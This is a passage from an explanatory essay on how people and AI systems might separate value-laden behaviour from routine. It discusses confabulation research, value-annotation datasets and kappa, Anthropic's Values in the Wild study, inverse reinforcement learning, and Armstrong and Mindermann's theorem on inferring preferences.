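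Even a clear justification may misdescribe why the speaker acted. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

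Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what influenced them and instead rely on common ideas about why someone would choose a thing. A shopper who says she liked the knit is giving a common reason for choosing stockings. But the last pair she handled may really have seemed finer to her, in which case she is wrong only about what caused that impression.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found errors that are harder to explain away. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in about 13% of these trials, and the figure was no more than 26% even including those who later said they had suspected something. One participant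 who was given the wrong photograph mentioned liking earrings, although the woman they had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers found little difference in emotion, detail or confidence between the reasons people gave for switched faces and those they gave for their real choices.

People might know their own minds better on serious matters than on which faces they find attractive. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested this in 2012 with a survey on moral questions. After participants rated the statements, a hidden strip of paper reversed the meaning of two of them, so that someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have rejected it. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Many of them argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

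A sincere but mistaken reason can still reveal what a person values. The shopper thinks a fine knit is a good reason to prefer one pair to another, and on Scheffler's account, treating considerations as reasons is part of valuing a thing. Suppose the train passenger also left home late because she lingered over breakfast, has forgotten this, and sincerely blames the signals. She is wrong about the cause, but she has still shown that she thinks she should account for being late.

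How much this reveals about her in particular depends on whether other people would have said the same. Nisbett and Wilson argued that onlookers who guess at someone's reasons tend to give the same ones as the person concerned. If every latecomer blames the signals, the excuse is better evidence about the customs of the office than about any one employee. An unusual reason is better evidence about an individual, even when it is false.

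The moral survey limits this defence of mistaken reasons, because people who argue for a principle and then for its opposite can't have a settled commitment to both. A rule that gives justifications more weight than choices would have to account for this, for example by checking whether the person gives the same reason a week later and acts on it when it is inconvenient.

### How often annotators find a value

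Researchers who label text for values make these judgements thousands of times, usually without knowing the occasion for the text. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, collected the tweets that Liscio later used. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, collected comments from Reddit. Both teams trained students to apply moral foundations theory. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, instead asked members of the American public to rate posts on X for the 19 values in Schwartz's later list. Pretnar Žagar, in *Agree to Disagree*, describes a smaller exercise on parliamentary speeches, run by a project at the University of Helsinki.

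| Project | Material | Labels | Share without a value | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover and colleagues | 35,108 tweets on seven topics | Ten moral virtues and vices, or "nonmoral" | About 49% | Low on the standard measure, reasonably high after adjustment |
| Trager and colleagues | 16,123 Reddit comments | Six moral foundations, "thin morality" or non-moral | About 60% | Low on the standard measure, medium to high after adjustment |
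| Epstein and colleagues | 5,211 posts on X | 19 values, each rated from 0 to 6 | Not comparable, because researchers selected posts likely to express values | Average correlation of 0.20 between two people |
| Pretnar Žagar | 140 speeches that mention AI | Up to three of 67 values, "none" or "more context" | 7 of 20 speeches for one annotator, who sometimes asked for context instead | Poor, except for one fair score on the Finnish speeches |

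The shares of tweets and comments without a value don't show how much of social media is value-neutral, because both teams favoured text that was likely to be moral. For each topic, Hoover and colleagues used a program to score tweets for every virtue and vice. They took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each virtue and vice, and added only 500 tweets with unremarkable scores. Even so, annotators did not agree on any moral value for nearly half of the collection.

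The share of posts labelled non-moral depends heavily on the topic. It was about 29% for tweets on Hurricane Sandy and over 90% for tweets from a collection of hate speech and offensive language. Annotators evidently saw no moral concern in most of the tweets from that collection, even though an insult can show whom a writer despises. On Reddit, they labelled 1,160 comments from a nostalgia forum as non-moral and only 450 from a relationship-advice forum, although they had read about the same number from each.

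One of the tweets labelled "nonmoral" announces that the Baltimore police will give an update on their investigation into Freddie Gray, whose death had led to protests. Like the train driver, its author reports a fact that other people want to know. The author may have believed that the police owed the public an explanation, but the wording doesn't show it.

The nonmoral label covers some tweets in which annotators see different moral values, as well as those in which they see none. Hoover and colleagues kept a moral label only if at least half of a tweet's annotators had chosen it, and Liscio notes that tweets without any majority label count as nonmoral. If one annotator sees care in a tweet, another sees fairness and a third sees loyalty, the tweet is labelled nonmoral even though all three think it expresses a moral value.

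### Moral judgements that name no value

Trager and colleagues gave their annotators an extra label, "thin morality", for comments that voice a moral judgement without clearly referring to any of the six foundations. An example would be "that's just wrong", written about a stranger's behaviour. By majority vote, annotators applied the label to 2,414 comments, more than for any single foundation. In the nostalgia forum, they used it 207 times and the labels for the six foundations only 68 times combined.

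A writer who says "that's just wrong" is clearly judging something, so a researcher should count such comments as value-laden, but can learn almost nothing from them about which value is at stake. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) focused on which value was at stake when reusing the comments, and treated thin morality as the absence of every foundation. "That's just wrong" therefore gets the same record as a comment with no moral content.

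The same study also widened the category of moral text by counting a foundation as present if even one annotator had chosen it. If only one of four annotators sees loyalty in a comment, the comment is non-moral under the majority rule but expresses loyalty under the rule used for Mformer. The share of a dataset reported as value-neutral therefore depends partly on how the researchers combined the annotators' answers.

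### What the agreement figures measure

The Twitter and Reddit teams both used kappa, a common measure of how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It is hard to score well on a rare label. In an invented example, two annotators read 100 comments. Each marks ten as expressing purity, and four of these are the same comments. They also agree that 84 comments don't express purity, so they agree on 88 in total.

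Two people who each marked a tenth of the comments would agree on about 82 by chance. Kappa is the six agreements beyond chance divided by the 18 that were possible, or 0.33. The adjusted measure that both teams also report sets chance agreement at one half for a yes-or-no label and gives 0.76 for the same answers. Both figures are correct, but the higher one depends mostly on the 84 comments that neither annotator marked. The annotators agreed on only a quarter of the 16 comments in which at least one of them saw purity.

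High adjusted agreement thus shows that annotators usually agree that a particular value is absent, not that they agree on whether a text contains any value. In *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), which concerns posts on a Chinese social network, coders did generally agree on whether moral sentiment was present, though they were less consistent about which kind dominated. Hoover and colleagues, however, thought it was often hard to determine conclusively whether a text expresses moral sentiment at all, because such judgements are subjective.

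The two teams told annotators to aim for consistency but not to suppress their own judgement to reach agreement. Trager and colleagues chose their five main annotators from a group of 27, partly because those five agreed well with other annotators. Untrained readers would probably disagree more.

Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. In 2022, Johannes Kiesel and colleagues published a dataset of 5,270 short arguments, each with a conclusion and a supporting premise. Annotators imagined asking the arguer why the premise was important, then chose whichever of 54 values could complete the answer. Their agreement was about 0.49 on a scale similar to kappa, which is moderate for such a long list. The dataset led to ValueEval, a series of competitions in detecting values with software. The 2023 competition used 9,324 arguments and grouped the values into 20 categories.

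The question resembles Anscombe's "Why?" and suits arguments, because someone arguing for a policy is already justifying it. The train driver isn't arguing for anything, and asking him why it is important that a signal failed would draw out a value he hadn't expressed. The 2024 competition switched to individual sentences from news articles and political manifestos, where much of the text reports facts. Its annotators could assign none of the 19 values to a sentence, so they first had to decide whether it expressed one.

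### Readers who find their own values

Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 people rate 30 posts each, with about six raters per post. Participants first had to complete a training exercise and pass a short test on what the values meant. When two people ranked the 19 values in the same post, their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.20. The correlation between each person and the average of everyone else was 0.26.

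These numbers understate how often people agree that a post expresses no values. If two raters gave all 19 values a zero, they agreed perfectly, but the researchers had to drop the pair because a correlation is undefined when the scores don't vary. If one rater saw only humility and another only caring, they agreed that 17 values were absent, yet their correlation would be slightly below zero. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is very conservative and use it to compare methods. The measure can't show how well people agree on the boundary between value-laden and value-neutral posts, because it leaves out the clearest cases of agreement that a post is neutral.

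Participants' comments help to explain the disagreements. One post warned of a powerful solar storm and cited an official forecast, much as the driver reported the signal failure. One participant saw concern for others in the decision to share information about an important event. Another thought of the northern lights and saw humility and a love of nature. Both understood the post correctly, but the first was judging the act of posting and the second was judging what the post described.

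In another case, a footballer publicly thanked a childhood teacher. One reader saw care for the people who help us, and another saw a story about success.

For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, personal security and independent thought, how strongly readers held a value also helped to predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their values onto what they read. People who care about a value may also be better at noticing it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because there is no independent record of what the posts express.

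This is a reason to ask who annotated other datasets. Of the 13 students who labelled the tweets for Hoover and colleagues, ten described themselves as at least slightly liberal. They also gave purity the lowest average importance of the five moral foundations, at 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 5. If the pattern Epstein and colleagues found also holds for purity, these annotators would have missed purity in some tweets where a more religious group would have seen it.

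### When an annotator declines to answer

The Helsinki project studied which values politicians connect with AI. Its researchers took 20 speeches in each of seven languages or national varieties and kept only the sentences that mentioned AI. They found no suitable established list of values, so they compiled their own list of 67. Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches had more than one annotator, so the agreement scores are based on 40 short texts.

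Pretnar Žagar calls the results abysmal and gives several reasons. With up to three values per speech, there were 50,184 possible answers, and some of the values were near-synonyms, such as compassion and empathy. The scores counted partial overlap but treated near-synonyms as different values. A shorter list of values might have removed much of this disagreement.

It would not have removed the disagreement over whether to answer at all. One annotator abstained on seven of 20 speeches, writing either "none" or "more context". Another assigned values to most of the speeches that the first had marked "none". An annotator who writes "none" claims that the text expresses no value, while one who asks for more context leaves the question open. If the train passenger's message reached an annotator without any sign of who was reading it, "more context" would be the sensible reply.

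Annotators also disagreed about whose values to record. In 2017 the British politician Kemi Badenoch told Parliament that many members enjoyed driving and saw driverless cars as a threat to their hobby. She asked them to consider people like her, who hated driving and had better things to do with their time. The sceptics she described might value independence from machines. She might value convenience, and perhaps also independence, since a driverless car would free her from driving. An annotator who lists every value mentioned would record both sides' values, but anyone using that list to infer what Badenoch cares about would wrongly attribute the sceptics' values to her.

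### When a classifier disagrees with the majority

When annotators disagree, a prediction counted as a mistake may still match what some of them chose. Liscio trained BERT, a language model, to label the tweets that Hoover and colleagues had collected, and examined the predictions that contradicted the majority. In every test, at least one annotator had agreed with BERT in more than half of these cases. The share was about 80% when BERT was trained and tested on tweets about the same topic, and about 50% when it was trained on one topic and tested on the six others.

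Liscio concludes that most of the errors are not severe. That seems fair for a tweet that split the annotators two to one, since the majority label is open to dispute. But a label chosen by only one of three or four annotators may also be a mistake, and the more the annotators disagree, the more likely a wrong prediction is to match one of their labels. A stronger test would compare the program with random guesses that use each label equally often.

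In 59% to 67% of its errors, depending on the test, the program called a tweet nonmoral when the majority had seen a value, or found a value in a tweet labelled nonmoral. Most of the other errors confused one moral foundation with another. When the program had learned from a single topic, its most common error on other topics was to miss the value altogether. People express values differently when writing about a hurricane than when writing about an election, so a program can mistake unfamiliar language for neutral language.

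### Drawing the line by instruction

*Values in the Wild*, an Anthropic study, separated value-laden from value-neutral conversations in two stages. It started with 700,000 conversations between users and Claude models, and used a model to discard those in which the assistant could answer mainly from facts. This left 308,210, or 44%. A model then listed the values that users had explicitly stated in the remaining conversations, with instructions to ignore requests for facts or technical help. It found none in 54.9% of them, so only about one in five of the original conversations both passed the filter and contained a value the user had stated.

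To study how the assistant responded to users' values, the researchers gave the model a different instruction, which was to consider what each user "expresses or strongly implies". The model then found a human value in 64.3% of the same conversations, compared with 45.1% when only explicit statements counted. The two instructions differ in other ways too, but the words "strongly implies" probably account for much of the gap. Under that wording, the passenger's apology would count because it presupposes a value, even though it doesn't state one.

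For the assistant, the researchers also counted values it showed only in how it framed a reply or what it recommended. By that count, only 1.4% of conversations had no assistant values. Some of the difference from users is real, because an assistant gives advice while many users just ask for it. But the researchers also deliberately applied a stricter rule to users, to protect their privacy. In their example, a user choosing between a resort and a modest campsite for a family reunion mentions the cost and says they want everyone to come and the family to grow closer. Under the stricter rule, the researchers would record "family bonds" but not a wish to include poorer relatives.

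Human reviewers accepted the model's lists of human values in 93.8% of 80 sampled conversations. This is much better than the agreement in the Helsinki exercise, but the reviewers had the easier task of judging whether the model's answer was reasonable, whereas the Helsinki annotators worked alone from a blank form. The researchers did not measure how well the reviewers agreed with each other, so the figure doesn't show that two people working independently would have drawn the same boundary.

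Filtering out factual conversations also hides values that lead people to seek information. One of the researchers' examples of a mostly factual question is what the symptoms of diabetes are. A father might ask this only because he is worried about his son, who has been thirsty all week. The filter would probably remove his question before the search for values began, because it sorts conversations by the kind of answer the assistant has to give. The researchers can reasonably defend this, since a student with an exam could type the same question, and a model's guess about the motive would often be wrong.

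The rule can also attribute values to people on little evidence. The most common human value was authenticity, found in 3.8% of the conversations that passed the filter, followed by efficiency and clarity. Authenticity appeared most often when users wanted help with marketing, fiction or job applications. In one published example, a user complains that the title of a listing for an imitation dessert is too long and hard to read, and the model records clarity, conciseness and efficiency as the user's values. The user may care about clear writing in general, or may only want to sell the product.

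## What follows from treating all behaviour as evidence

An observer who can't decide whether toothbrushing is value-laden might skip the question, count everything a person does as evidence, and hope that enough data will answer it. Inverse reinforcement learning, a well-developed method in AI research, makes this possible.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a numerical score for situations or actions, and a program learns by trial and error to score highly. Chess has an obvious reward function, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but cleaning a table does not. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed working backwards, with a program that watches people act and looks for a reward function that explains what they do.

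In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this work alongside a similar tradition in economics. The largest real-world application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But travellers usually have a destination and some reason for choosing their route, while much of what people do on an ordinary evening is less deliberate.

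### From choices to a reward function

People don't always do what is best by their own lights. Most versions of the method therefore assume only that people choose an action more often the more it is worth to them:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The left side is the probability that a person takes action a in situation s. Q(s, a) is what the action is worth to them, including both the immediate reward and the rewards they can expect later, which usually count for less the further off they are. β (beta) measures how reliably they pick better options. At zero they choose at random, and as β rises they come closer to always choosing the best. exp is the exponential function and ∝ means "is proportional to", so an observer finds each probability by calculating exp(βQ) for every option and dividing each result by the total.

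Suppose a woman can either brush her teeth at bedtime or go straight to bed, and β is 1. If brushing is worth 2.2 more to her than not brushing, the formula gives a 90% chance that she brushes. If it is worth only 0.4 more, the chance is 60%. An observer who watches her for long enough can work backwards from how often she brushes to estimate the difference in value.

Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. They assume that people always choose what is best for them but respond partly to things an observer can't see, such as a headache. They usually also assume that these unseen influences vary independently from one occasion to the next. Rawat and Rust call this a restrictive assumption, which researchers make to keep the computation manageable. A habit is an unseen influence that can last for years, so it badly violates this assumption.

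### Extending the method to almost any behaviour

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the same formula can be used to interpret many kinds of behaviour, including behaviour that nobody meant as a message. They call behaviour that fits this formula a reward-rational choice. To interpret it, an observer needs to know which options the person was choosing from, even if nobody listed them, and needs a way to translate each option into something a reward function can score, such as a robot's path through a room.

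For example, someone who switches off a robot makes it stay where it is, when they could have let it carry on with its plan. The robot can therefore infer that the person preferred it to stop, and can avoid similar plans in future.

The behaviour may even be over before the robot arrives. If shoes are lined up by the front door, somebody put them there, so Jeon and colleagues think a robot can learn something about what the household wants. An untrodden carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have avoided walking on it. On this approach, the man who explains that his train was late is also making a choice, since he could have said nothing or blamed his alarm clock.

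These inferences are often sensible, but they depend on which options the observer assumes the person considered. A woman who has brushed her teeth every night since childhood may never consider going to bed without brushing. If brushing is her only option, the formula gives it a probability of 1 whatever she values, so watching her brush reveals nothing about her values. But if the observer assumes that she also considered not brushing, every night she brushes counts as evidence that brushing matters to her. The formula can represent value-neutral behaviour, but only if the observer leaves out the options the person never considered.

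Lowering β doesn't solve the problem, because a low β models people as choosing almost at random, and habitual behaviour is regular. Unless the observer changes something else in the model, regular behaviour will look like a strong preference.

Jeon and colleagues don't claim that the formula fits everything people do. They warn that an observer who wrongly guesses the unstated options may infer the wrong rewards. A robot with a mistaken model of people could even end up with a worse reward function than one a designer wrote by hand.

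### Thirty nights of toothbrushing

What an observer can infer from repeated acts depends heavily on whether each act is a separate choice, as an invented example shows. An observer sees someone brush their teeth on 30 nights out of 30 and wants to know whether this person values health highly. The observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that they do. People who value health highly choose to brush with probability 0.9, and other people with probability 0.6.

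If every night is a separate choice, someone who values health highly is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely to brush on a given night as someone who doesn't. The ratios for independent choices multiply, so 30 nights of brushing favour high value by 1.5^30, or about 190,000 to 1. Jeon and colleagues combine several observations of a person in the same way, provided the observations are independent once the reward function is fixed.

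The result is very different if the person decided to brush on the first night and has brushed out of habit ever since. Only the decision depended on what they value, so the odds that they value health highly are 1.5 to 1, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

A compromise is to assume that the person chooses on 10% of nights and acts from habit on the rest, and that habit leads to brushing 95% of the time, whatever the person values. The chance of brushing on any given night is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.945 for someone who values health highly, and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.915 for anyone else. Each night of brushing favours high value by a factor of only about 1.03, and 30 such nights favour it by a factor of about 2.6.

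| Assumption | Odds after 30 nights | Probability of high value after 30 nights | Odds after 365 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night is a separate choice | 190,000 to 1 | Over 0.99999 | About 2 × 10^64 to 1 |
| One decision began a habit that explains the rest | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 |
| A real choice on 10% of nights, otherwise habit | 2.6 to 1 | 0.72 | About 130,000 to 1 |

The person did the same thing in all three cases, and more data doesn't make the conclusions converge. After a year, the observer who allows for occasional choices is almost certain that the person values health highly, while the one who assumes a single decision has learned nothing since the first night.

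A record of brushing on all 30 nights can't show which assumption is right, because a perfect habit and an intense preference make it almost equally likely. Across the two kinds of people, someone who decides once and then has a habit that never fails has a 75% chance of brushing every night. Someone who chooses afresh each night, but cares enough about brushing to do it with probability 0.99, has a 74% chance.

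### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from habits

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes the person's errors and habits. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π, a complete description of what the person does in every situation, so watching for longer would add no information.

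A planner p and a reward function R together explain a person's observed behaviour, the policy π, if the planner turns the reward function into exactly that policy, written p(R) = π. The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

To prove this, it is enough to consider a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. It produces π from R, so the planner and R together fit π.

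For instance, one could claim that the woman who brushes every night hates having clean teeth more than anything else, and that her planner makes her brush regardless of what she wants. The claim is absurd, but it predicts every brushing correctly, and nothing she does will contradict it.

Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three extreme explanations that fit any behaviour at all.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
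|---|---|---|
| All behaviour is optimal | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| No behaviour reflects a reward | 0 for everything | Produces the person's actual behaviour from any reward function |
| All behaviour is as bad as possible | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

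Few people would defend the last of these, but the other two match the extreme positions on what counts as value-laden. Both predict Maria's and Ruth's behaviour perfectly. If all behaviour is optimal, then Maria, who brushes absent-mindedly, wants every stroke of the brush. If no behaviour reflects a reward, then Ruth, who brushes out of duty, is following a routine that has nothing to do with what she wants.

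Armstrong and Mindermann note in a footnote that one can also compromise between the extremes by dividing situations into two groups and applying a different extreme to each. An observer could say that on weekdays the woman gets a reward for brushing and maximises it, while at weekends she has no rewards and merely acts, or could equally say the reverse. This works for any division, so everything a person does is compatible with every possible boundary between value-laden and value-neutral behaviour.

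Asking the woman about her reasons doesn't avoid the theorem, because answering a question is behaviour too. A planner could make people say they care about their health regardless of what they want. An observer who believes her assumes that what people say about their reasons usually reflects what they want. Liscio's rule of trusting justifications over choices when they conflict is an assumption of this kind.

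Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what a person wants, or how they fall short of it, that we can't settle by observing behaviour. Two examples are the claim that habit leads to brushing 95% of the time whatever a person values, and the claim that every night is a separate choice.

Knowing how someone reached a decision could help an observer infer what they value. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and think, from the cards she can see, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. An observer who could inspect her reasoning would know which motive she had, but only if they could tell the parts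 about the cards from the parts about Bob, and that is hard to do with a human brain.

The theorem matters in practice for software that acts on people's behalf. Using earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that such software can't rule out a large loss by being cautious if it has only behaviour as evidence. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

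### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, so scientists usually prefer simpler ones. A planner that makes someone brush even when doing so goes against her deepest wishes seems like the kind of contrived explanation that a preference for simplicity should exclude.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits a person also yields the person's behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward function produces that behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. But the extreme explanations are hardly any longer than that program. For example, the explanation on which all behaviour is optimal needs only the program for the behaviour and a few extra lines that give a reward of 1 for whatever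 action that program produces and search for the action with the highest reward. The extreme explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. One explanation is that the woman wants healthy teeth and is fairly good at getting what she wants. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it acts, we get another explanation, in which she wants rotten teeth and is fairly bad at getting them. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the second takes only a slightly longer program.

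Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the extreme ones. They point out that a full account of someone's irrationality would need a great deal of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and a person's own view can change with the order of the questions. A sensible explanation would have to settle all of this, and the behaviour doesn't determine how.

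That seems right, but it is the weaker part of the case. The problem of reversed signs remains even if the sensible explanation is quite simple.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, but the inventor would need to know the correct explanation first. They also considered measures that count a program's running time, and others that limit the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner, and found that extreme explanations still do well.

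People still judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't derive from watching behaviour. An observer who wants to separate value-laden behaviour from routine will need to find out what those assumptions are and whether the person being observed shares them.

### What an assumed model can recover

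Most researchers get around the theorem by assuming a planner in advance, usually the one in the formula with β. Rawat and Rust explain that, if the formula is correct, the probabilities of two actions determine the difference in what they are worth, but not how much of an action's worth comes from immediate reward and how much from later rewards. In the earlier example, a 90% chance of brushing implied a difference of 2.2, but the woman may love the taste of mint, or she may find brushing tedious and do it for the sake of her teeth.

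A reward function that scores each action by the logarithm of its probability always fits behaviour perfectly. It rewards each action for its own sake, regardless of its future consequences. An observer learns as little from it about why the woman brushes as from the extreme explanation that all behaviour is optimal.

The two accounts of her brushing predict different behaviour if her circumstances change. Once she has taken Tom's pill against tooth decay, she should stop brushing if she did it for her teeth and carry on if she likes the mint. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant. However, the proof assumes a correct model of the person. If she goes on brushing after taking the pill, she may enjoy it, or she may not have broken the habit.

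Economists often fix the reward of one action in each situation instead. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues (2026) assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero, which let them work out what each further episode was worth. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is false, the model can match people's behaviour perfectly and still get their rewards wrong. Assuming that a night without brushing is worth zero to everyone would be risky, since some people would lie awake feeling dirty.

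Beliefs cause similar trouble. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies can guess that he made a mistake. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves, because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win. An observer can seldom be so sure of either the beliefs or the goals of someone at home in the evening.

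Some purposes don't require knowing the true reward function. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about behaviour in new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. Someone restocking the bathroom only needs to know that the woman will keep brushing, while someone deciding whether to offer her the pill needs to know why she brushes.

### When the assumed model is wrong

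Nobody has a fully accurate model of how people turn wants into behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows mathematically how far a model can be from the truth before an observer draws false conclusions.

If the observer assumes that people always act optimally, any error they make can mislead the observer about what they value. The formula with β does better, because an observer who is wrong only about β still correctly ranks every possible way of behaving. For instance, a woman whose β is 2 brushes 90% of the time even if brushing is worth only 1.1 more to her than not brushing. An observer who assumes that her β is 1 will put the difference at 2.2, twice the true value, but will still rank her preferences correctly.

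An observer who only wants to know which behaviour would be best for a person can still use the formula even if the person doesn't follow it at all, as long as the person takes every available action sometimes and the best one most often. Many habits meet this condition. If brushing is the best thing for the woman to do by her own standards, an observer who mistakes her habit for a series of choices will still be right that she is better off brushing, but may be wrong about how much it matters to her.

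The man who took up running after his father's heart attack might not pass it. If he injures his knee, he may know that he should rest but still go running most mornings because his alarm rang. The observer would conclude that running is what he most wants to do, and an assistant that relied on that conclusion might try to help by planning him a longer route.

Other mistakes are more dangerous. In each of the three standard models that Skalse and Abate examined, an observer can get some reward functions badly wrong after even the slightest error about how much less a person cares about later rewards than about immediate ones. The same is true of errors about what the person's actions lead to. This matters for toothbrushing because nearly all of its benefit comes later. An observer can't tell how much the woman cares about keeping her teeth at seventy without assuming how much less she cares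 about rewards that far off.

Skalse and Abate's results concern what an observer can guarantee, so they don't show that serious mistakes are common. They also found that a small change in behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred rewards, but their proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent about everything, and they consider such people unlikely. In 2021 experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan and colleagues confirmed that a wrong model can produce large errors but also found, more encouragingly, that a more accurate model reduces them.

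A better model of habit is therefore worth having even if it is imperfect. Some researchers have tried to learn the model of the person from data instead of specifying it by hand. According to Skalse and Abate, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the model and the rewards in separate steps, and concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

### Reading values into routine, and missing them

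An observer can mistake routine for an expression of values, or dismiss conduct as neutral when it does express them. Habit starts most everyday activities, according to diary research by Rebar and colleagues, so either mistake could distort how the observer interprets a large part of someone's day.

Reading values into routine behaviour produces false confidence. An assistant that plans a woman's meals might count 30 nights of toothbrushing as 30 separate choices to protect her health. She then tells it that she would rather enjoy her food than live to be a hundred. Even if the assistant treats this remark as 100 times as likely from someone who doesn't value health highly, it still puts the odds that she values it highly at about 1,900 to 1, so it keeps planning meals around her health. If it had counted the brushing as one choice, the odds after her remark would be about 67 to 1 against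 her valuing health highly.

The mistake also arises when someone else has caused the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann mention programs that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people really like the products. More effective advertising increases sales and so makes the evidence seem stronger.

Setting too much behaviour aside leads to a different mistake. Suppose a man phones his mother every Sunday at six, out of habit, and talks about the weather. An observer who discards routine behaviour will discard the calls, though they may be the best evidence of what he cares about. If he also goes bungee jumping once, the observer will count that in full, because it was obviously a choice. The observer will then conclude that the man loves adventure and has no particular attachment to his family. This approach is more likely to miss values that people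 live by every day, such as loyalty, faith or cleanliness, than values they act on rarely.

An observer can make both mistakes about the same act. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Miriam gets a flu vaccination only because she wants to avoid the flu. An inverse reinforcement learning program might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then attribute to her a value she doesn't hold and miss that she values avoiding the flu.

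As a remedy, De Font-Reaulx proposes representing how a person's values depend on one another. On this proposal, an outcome's value to a person is its value in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they care about. If the woman believes that brushing will cut her chance of toothache from 30% to 10%, then brushing is worth a fifth as much to her as avoiding toothache, plus anything she gets from the brushing itself.

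This structure also lets an observer infer values that no behaviour has revealed. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to act on that preference. Anyone who knows that he values his health can infer it. The proposal would have helped with Miriam, because a program could have looked for the purpose of vaccination. It helps less with Maria, because a program designed to treat every act as serving some value will also find one for her brushing.

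One mistake is also easier to notice than the other. The woman will probably complain about the lentils. The man may not realise that his assistant has ignored his Sunday calls until it books something else for six o'clock. If he is in a hurry, he may accept the booking, and the assistant will then count his acceptance as a choice.

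## Rules for discounting some behaviour

An observer could follow a rule for when to give behaviour less weight, rather than counting every act as a choice or ignoring routine altogether. Economists, roboticists and designers of recommendation software have proposed such rules. Psychologists have studied how people already discount some behaviour when they judge one another.

### Choices that conflict

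Economists traditionally infer preferences from choices. If someone takes an apple when she could have had a pear, they infer that she prefers the apple. This works badly when people's choices change with the setting. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed relying only on the consistent part of a person's behaviour. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

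For example, a man picks strawberry jam whenever the shop has only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when it has thirty. He never takes another flavour when he could have strawberry, so strawberry is better for him than the rest. We can't tell from his choices whether strawberry is better for him than no jam, because he has chosen each over the other.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule ignores what they call ancillary conditions, which are circumstances that may sway a choice but that an economist doesn't treat as part of the options, such as which option is the default or how far ahead the person decides. Suppose a woman chooses the gym over a film if she decides the day before, but the film if she decides that evening. Some would trust the earlier choice because she was calmer, and others the later one because she could feel how tired she was. Bernheim and Rangel think we can't tell from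 her choices which one to trust, so they rank neither option above the other.

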